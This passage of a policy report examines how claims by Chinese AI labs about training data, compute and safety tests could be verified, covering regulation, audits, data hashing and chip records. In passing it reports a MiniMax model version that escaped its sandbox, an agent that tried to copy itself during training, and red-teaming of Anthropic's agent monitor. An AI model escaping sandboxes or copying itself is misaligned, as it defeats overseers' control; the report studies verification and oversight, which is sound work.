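Close supervision may even discourage publication. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) cites Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore. She says American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money, while Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because a model with a dangerous reputation may struggle to win over regulators and investors. If she is right, a Chinese lab that found a serious risk would have more to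 lose by announcing it than Anthropic would.

The favourable view is sound on content and data handling, where the rules are specific and an authority can punish violations, but it has much less support on dangerous capabilities. A filing number shows that a service went through the process, but it is not evidence that the model can't help with a cyberattack. The CAC may have privately asked for tests of dangerous capabilities, but there is no public evidence that it did.

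### The Chinese commitments and the Seoul signature

Chinese labs have promised more openness than the law requires. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. CAICT announced the commitments, and an industry alliance under the same ministry as CAICT led them. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the main promises were to attack their own models to look for severe threats, be open about what frontier models can and can't do, and set up internal bodies responsible for safety. The companies also promised suitable precautions for open-source releases, which matters more in China than elsewhere.

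Much of the wording resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Western companies signed in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached others. The Seoul text goes further on one point, because signatories agreed to define levels of risk they would not accept, explain what they would do if a model reached them, and publish this as a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also agreed to be open about how they carried out the framework, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive business information out of proportion to the public benefit, in which case they were to share more with trusted parties, including their own governments.

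Z.ai missed that deadline. In July 2026, 17 months after the summit, the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that it publish a safety framework. The document Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, published in November, comes closest. It proposes how developers of open-weight models in general should manage risk, but does not commit Z.ai to stopping at a particular threshold. Mistral, which also signed in Seoul, fell short too and came last in the institute's index.

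Compliance with the December commitments is harder to judge because they promise transparency without specifying which documents to publish or when. DeepSeek published safety results for R1 nine months after signing, then released V3.2 without mentioning safety tests. Press coverage of SemiAnalysis's count doesn't separate models released before signing from those released after, so it can't show whether signing changed anything.

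Nobody can fine a company for breaking these promises. Singer still gives them some weight because of who backs them. Earlier recommendations from the same alliance became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. ChinAI reports that CAICT also works with the alliance to recruit companies for its safety tests. CAICT is therefore well placed to check whether signatories keep their promises, but the public would find out only if it published results for each company.

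### What Z.ai and MiniMax told investors

Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave them a stronger legal reason to be accurate than any other lab in this group has. CAISI describes Z.ai as the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, at a valuation of about $7 billion. Under Hong Kong law, investors who lose money because of an untrue statement in a prospectus can claim compensation from the company's directors, among others, and a seriously false statement can be a crime. An important omission can also make a prospectus untrue.

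The documents are good evidence about the companies' finances. They report revenue of about RMB 312 million ($43 million) for Zhipu in 2024 and about $53 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025. Both companies' losses were several times their revenue. MiniMax also had to address the copyright lawsuit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had brought over its video generator, a dispute that a technical report would be unlikely to mention.

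Outsiders can use a lab's published accounts to check claims about its training costs. In its annual results, Z.ai reported spending RMB 3.18 billion, or roughly $440 million, on research and development in 2025. Training any one GLM model that year can't have cost more than this, unless the company recorded the cost elsewhere. DeepSeek is privately owned and publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't set a similar limit on its spending.

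The legal protection covers only what the companies have to tell investors. Hong Kong's rules don't require them to list training datasets or publish the results of testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. A prospectus can say in general terms that AI may produce harmful content and that the company might face claims over its data. Lawyers include such warnings to protect the company, and the wording would probably be much the same whether or not the company had tested for the danger.

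Listed companies must also promptly publish news that would significantly affect their share price. This is the only duty on these labs that could force a quick public announcement of a safety failure, but it depends on whether investors would care. A lab would probably have to disclose that an agent had attacked a major customer, but might not have to disclose that one had tried to copy itself during training. Z.ai also plans to list in Shanghai, which would require another prospectus and bring more questions from a regulator.

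### Which EU duties reach a Chinese open-weight model

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as offering it on that market. A Hangzhou lab that posts weights for Europeans to download therefore has duties under the Act, even if it has no office or paying customers in the EU.

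The ordinary duties are to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including requests by rights holders not to use their work
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The Act exempts open-source models below the largest size from the first two of these, and their developers don't need to appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. EU law therefore requires them to disclose information to the public but not to authorities or customers, which is roughly the reverse of what China requires.

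The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers must name their web crawlers and the large public datasets they used, and large companies must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. Developers may describe licensed data more generally. DeepSeek's report on V4 names no datasets, so it would not satisfy the template. With a list of the top domains, a publisher would at least know whether its website was among those from which DeepSeek had taken the most content.

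An open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people use, change and share it freely. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require users above a certain size to sign a separate commercial agreement. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets these conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro very probably does not, because larger companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement.

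The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, used a third of that. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters, so by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token it would reach the threshold at:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot used about 15 trillion tokens for the older K2.5, so K3.1 Pro has very likely passed the threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. A list of these models is public, but most of the other information goes only to the Commission's AI Office.

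Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, including R1 and Qwen 3, have until August 2027 to comply. V4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came later, so they don't get this delay.

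None of the five labs appears to have published a training summary in the Commission's format for its current flagship model, and none was among the first signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice in August 2025. A company can comply with the law without signing the code. A lab could also have notified the AI Office privately, and outsiders might not know.

### US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 and makes no exception for foreign companies. It requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and to send confidential reports of serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks.

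The law probably does not cover most Chinese labs, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The listing documents show that Z.ai and MiniMax had revenues far below $500 million. Alibaba earns far more than that, so whether the law covers it depends on how much computing power it used. Outsiders would need the parameter and token counts of Qwen4-Max to estimate this.

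New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar scope after the legislature brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's law also imposes duties only on labs that meet its definition of a covered developer.

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but favours developers that train efficiently. The British and US governments found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. A model with that ability can stay below California's threshold, and Moonshot would then not have to report on it to the state.

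### Italy's questions to DeepSeek

Even where a law clearly applies, an authority may be unable to get answers from a company abroad. On January 28, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot and gave them 20 days to reply. It asked which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purpose and on what legal basis, whether they stored it in China, and what data they had used to train the model.

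DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient. EU data protection law covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU, and Italians had been using the chatbot. On January 30 the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

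The Garante could make it harder for DeepSeek to serve Italians, but it could not send inspectors to Hangzhou or make anyone there answer. Its order also covered only the chatbot, so Italians could still download the weights of R1 and run them. An authority has more influence over a company that wants to stay in its market. DeepSeek did settle a separate case with Italy's competition authority by agreeing to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can make things up. The settlement did not require the company to disclose information about its training data.

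DeepSeek later gave a partial answer to the Garante's question about training data on its public page about how it trains its models.

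## How private claims could be verified

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it had trained its models on and got no useful reply. Even if DeepSeek had provided a full list of sources, the authority could not have compared it with the data. Several other claims by Chinese labs are equally hard to check by reading the labs' documents or testing the finished models.

| Type of claim | Example | Records that could settle it |
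|---|---|---|
| Training data | The sources of the 33 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek's V4-Pro | The data, crawler logs, contracts |
| Computing power | The GPU hours DeepSeek reports for V3 | Cluster logs, chip inventory |
| Internal safety tests | DeepSeek's reported tests for frontier risks | Tasks, scores, dates |
| Internal models | The version of MiniMax's M4 that left its sandbox | That version's weights, incident logs |
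| Decisions after tests | Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Dated test results, minutes, messages |

Outsiders could access these records in three ways. An auditor could inspect them inside the company. The lab could publish fingerprints of its data and models during training and reveal samples of them later. Or inspectors could use records from the chips and data centres used for training.

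### Audits with access

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, defines four levels of audit. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning and token probabilities, and switch off the safety filters. The company also shares a limited amount of private information about the system and its own decisions. The proposal's broader list of what auditors could access includes safety documents, staff interviews, details of past incidents and subsets of the training data. An auditor who has seen only a subset of the data can confirm that those files match the lab's description, but can't verify the full list of sources.

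For M4, MiniMax and the auditor would first agree in writing on the scope of the audit. The auditor would then get the incident logs and the version that left its sandbox, and repeat the original task in a new sandbox to see how often the model tries to escape. The auditor would run the same task on the public version to see whether MiniMax's changes had worked. Finally, the auditor would interview the staff who decided to launch and check whether they had the test results before making that decision.

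An auditor would find it harder to judge whether a decision was the right response to a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The median score was 18%, and many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them. An auditor could establish that Moonshot removed data after a worrying test result, but couldn't tell whether the company had followed its own rules unless Moonshot had set a threshold beforehand.

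Auditors need to see far more than they can publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers give the public summaries and show the details to regulators, or to auditors under confidentiality agreements. For example, a lab might tell the public that it uses an internal model to write code, and tell the auditor which parts of the training process the model can change, how long it works without supervision and what share of its changes a human expert reviews.

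US frontier labs have already allowed outsiders to do some of this. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the non-profit evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has also given METR internal documents and answered its questions about the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Each case covered only part of the company.

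Access also doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the tested setting. An auditor can be more certain that a lab ran a test and got a particular result than that the model is safe.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. On September 29 six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

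Anthropic chose Faculty, consulting company Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

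Companies also pay their financial auditors, but regulators license those auditors and can punish them for bad work. AI evaluators have no such regulator, so a lab that dislikes one evaluator's findings can hire another next time. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having an independent body choose them would weaken their incentive to please the lab. Neither company has announced such an arrangement.

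The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about who controls publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8.

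Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. If that applies to Faculty, the first embedded evaluator, Faculty would need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve full reports, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, so readers could at least learn that something was missing.

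In a separate dispute, two of three employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors. By early December, neither company appeared to have published a report by an embedded evaluator.

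No Chinese lab appears to have made a similar pledge. MiniMax's promised review of M4 and Z.ai's use of two outside assessors after the ZCode leak come closest, but each concerns a single product or incident, whereas an embedded evaluator would already be at the lab before anyone knew which incident to investigate.

### Fingerprints of data and checkpoints

A lab can also commit itself to a record without showing it to anyone. It runs the file through a hash function to produce a short string of characters, then publishes the string. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string or construct a second file that matches it. An inspector who later receives the file can hash it and compare the result with the published string to check whether the lab has altered the file since publishing the string.

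Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, extended this idea to a whole training run. Their method has five steps:

1. The developer hashes every item in the training data, then combines these hashes with a random number to produce a "seed".
2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Changing any item would change both.
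3. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights.
4. The developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint could have come from the data listed for that part of the run, and retrains suspicious parts.

Most of the fifth step relies on a model's tendency to predict a text unusually well just after training on it. The verifier measures this as:

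memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

Loss, which membership inference also uses, measures how badly a model predicts text. If a lab claims that a model was trained on certain web pages between its fifth and sixth checkpoints, memorisation of those pages should jump at the sixth. When researchers created false checkpoints by averaging the weights of two real ones, the usual jumps did not appear.

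The verifier can get stronger evidence by retraining from one checkpoint on the listed data and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because hardware introduces some randomness. Without retraining, the new tests add only about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run, since the verifier can sample 1% of the data.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens, and also tested published models of up to one billion parameters. DeepSeek used about 3,750 times as many tokens for V4-Pro. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training. Choi and colleagues call the method an opening proposal rather than a proven guarantee, and no frontier developer appears to have used it.

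The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during training, so the developer can't hash that data in advance. It could cover V3's pre-training, but not R1's reinforcement learning stages. Many of the disputes about safety training and political refusals concern those later stages.

A newer approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer commits to a dataset and a starting model, then produces a proof for each training step. Software combines these into one short proof that the updates followed the agreed procedure and used only the committed data. The developer does not have to trust a verifier with the data, but the method covers only fine-tuning a limited set of parameters, not pre-training a whole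 model.

Neither method can show whether the developer described its data honestly. If a lab labels a pirated novel as licensed, the hash will prove only that the file hasn't changed.

### What random samples can and cannot catch

An inspector can look for false labels without reading the whole record. Suppose a lab lists the source and licence of every file, and 1% of the entries are wrong. Each randomly chosen entry has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that 300 entries include at least one wrong one is:

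1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A sample of 300 entries is enough for a million files or a billion, provided the inspector picks them at random after the lab has published its hash. Rarer errors require larger samples. If only 0.1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one, and the inspector needs about 3,000 entries to reach 95%. The inspector also has to recognise a false entry. If 1% are wrong but the inspector overlooks half of those in the sample, the chance of finding one among 300 falls to 78%.

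The calculation applies only to data the lab declared. A lab that trained on a million pirated books and left them out could still pass with 300 perfect samples. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a simple way to do this, in which a developer trains a model on private data, then trains it further on the declared data and presents only the second stage. Choi and colleagues' seed makes this harder because a verifier can check that the declared run began from the correct random weights.

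Retraining can also expose undeclared data, because the extra text changes the weights and the verifier's result won't match the lab's. But searching for it at random would be expensive. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and ten of them include undeclared text. Retraining 20 random segments would have about an 18% chance of hitting one of the ten. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to retrain about 260 segments, or roughly a quarter of the run. For V3's pre-training, that would take about 690,000 GPU hours and cost nearly $1.4 million at $2 an hour.

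Choi and colleagues narrow the search to segments in which the weights changed more than expected. In their GPT-2 experiment, adding 5% undeclared computer code to a single segment produced a visible spike. They warn that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could still escape notice, and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors inserted with a small amount of data.

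Even a complete record wouldn't settle every dispute over distillation. If a contractor secretly copied examples from Claude and sold them to a lab, the lab could truthfully record the contractor as the source.

### Records from chips and data centres

Computing power is easier to bound than data because it requires physical machines. Suppose a data centre's records show that a lab had 10,000 H800 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so the lab could have used at most:

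10,000 × 2.6 million × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

If the chips ran at a third of their rated speed, about what DeepSeek's figures imply for V3, the total would be roughly 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵, so inspectors couldn't tell from the number of chips alone whether the lab had crossed that threshold. They would also need the logs of the software that assigns chips to jobs, which show how long each job ran and on how many chips.

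A lab could falsify its own logs, so some proposals rely on evidence that is harder to alter. Each chip could occasionally store a hash of the model weights held in its memory. An inspector would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the lab to show which declared training run produced them. The lab would have to explain any hash that matched no declared run.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) shows how a lab could let an inspector check its claims without handing over its data or weights. The lab saves its code, data batches and model snapshots, and gives the inspector only their hashes. A separate computing cluster then runs the checks on the files. The inspector could learn, for example, what mix of data the lab used or how the final model performs on a benchmark. Both sides would have to trust the cluster, and building one that a Chinese lab and a US inspector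 both trust would take substantial work.

This route is the least mature of the three, and there appears to be no public case of inspectors using it on a frontier model. It has the same weakness as the data record, because inspectors can count only chips they know about. A lab could train in an undeclared data centre or rent chips abroad. A system built into Nvidia's chips would also miss training on Chinese chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply.

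### What stands in the way for Chinese labs

Labs everywhere worry that evaluators will take their methods to competitors. The US companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators and barring the evaluators from working at two labs at once. Chinese labs that publish their weights have slightly less to protect, but the verifier in Choi and colleagues' scheme would also need their data, training code and intermediate checkpoints.

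Copyright is another reason to keep the data closed. An auditor who found pirated books would create evidence that a court might later demand. Publishing a separate hash for every file would also carry some risk, because a publisher with an identical copy could compute its hash and look for a match. A single hash for the whole collection would avoid this, and the lab could still prove later that a particular file was part of it.

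Compute records could expose a lab to US sanctions if they showed that it had used restricted chips. The risk has grown for labs that rent computing power abroad, because on November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies use remotely (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A lab that had done nothing wrong might still hesitate to give US inspectors a list of its suppliers.

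Chinese law also limits what a lab can hand over. The Data Security Law, in force since 2021, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Other rules require a government security assessment before a company exports "important data" or large amounts of personal data. An audit inside China could avoid exporting the training data, but the auditor would still want to take notes and results out of the country.

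State-secrets rules make auditing a lab riskier because an auditor may not know in advance which material is sensitive. To check how a lab trained its model to refuse political questions, for example, an auditor would want the lab's blocked keywords, its test questions and any instructions from officials. Even if none of these were classified, the lab's lawyers would have good reason to ask the authorities before sharing them.

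Few Chinese labs would want CAISI as their auditor. Its parent, the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls, so a lab might fear that any cluster logs it showed CAISI would reach enforcement officials. Bessent has also said that US labs must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A US company would have similar worries about an evaluator that answered to the Chinese government.

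Individuals could also provide information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators legal safe harbours. Such laws could help a researcher in California who tests the public weights of Moonshot's Kimi, but they couldn't protect a Moonshot engineer in Beijing who revealed unpublished results.

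### Evaluators acceptable to both sides

The United States and China have solved a similar problem before. For years, China prevented US regulators from inspecting the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York. In August 2022 the two countries signed an agreement that allowed inspections, and US inspectors examined the records in Hong Kong that autumn. By December the US regulator said it had received complete access.

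That agreement came after Congress threatened to remove the companies from US stock exchanges. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no US listing to lose, and Chinese officials might consider training data more sensitive than company accounts. But the arrangement shows that inspectors can work on at least semi-neutral ground when both governments want the result.

Verification of an AI lab's claims could use an evaluator from a third country, or a joint team with members from both sides. The team could examine the files on an isolated cluster and take away only an agreed report. The UK's institute may not seem neutral to Beijing, since it tested Kimi K3 together with CAISI. Concordia AI knows Chinese labs well, but its work with Z.ai would make it a questionable choice to audit that company.

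The US and China opened a possible channel for such arrangements in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes matching announcements from both governments of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Bessent had proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York a few days earlier. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal left out chip export controls.

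The planned US-China channel for AI incidents will need information from the labs. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share and probably assign technical staff, who could work at existing safety institutes. Such contacts might eventually make joint tests easier.

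Before travelling to China in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Comparing test methods wouldn't require either side to open a lab. It could still be useful if the two countries agreed on what a test report must contain, because their results would then be easier to compare.

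The latest announced result concerns military AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Reports of the meeting mention no agreement on testing or inspecting commercial models, and it isn't clear whether the two governments held the separate dialogue session they had planned for November.

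On the day of the meeting, Trump also told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His opposition makes an international inspectorate unlikely under his administration, though it doesn't rule out a narrow agreement between the United States and China. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
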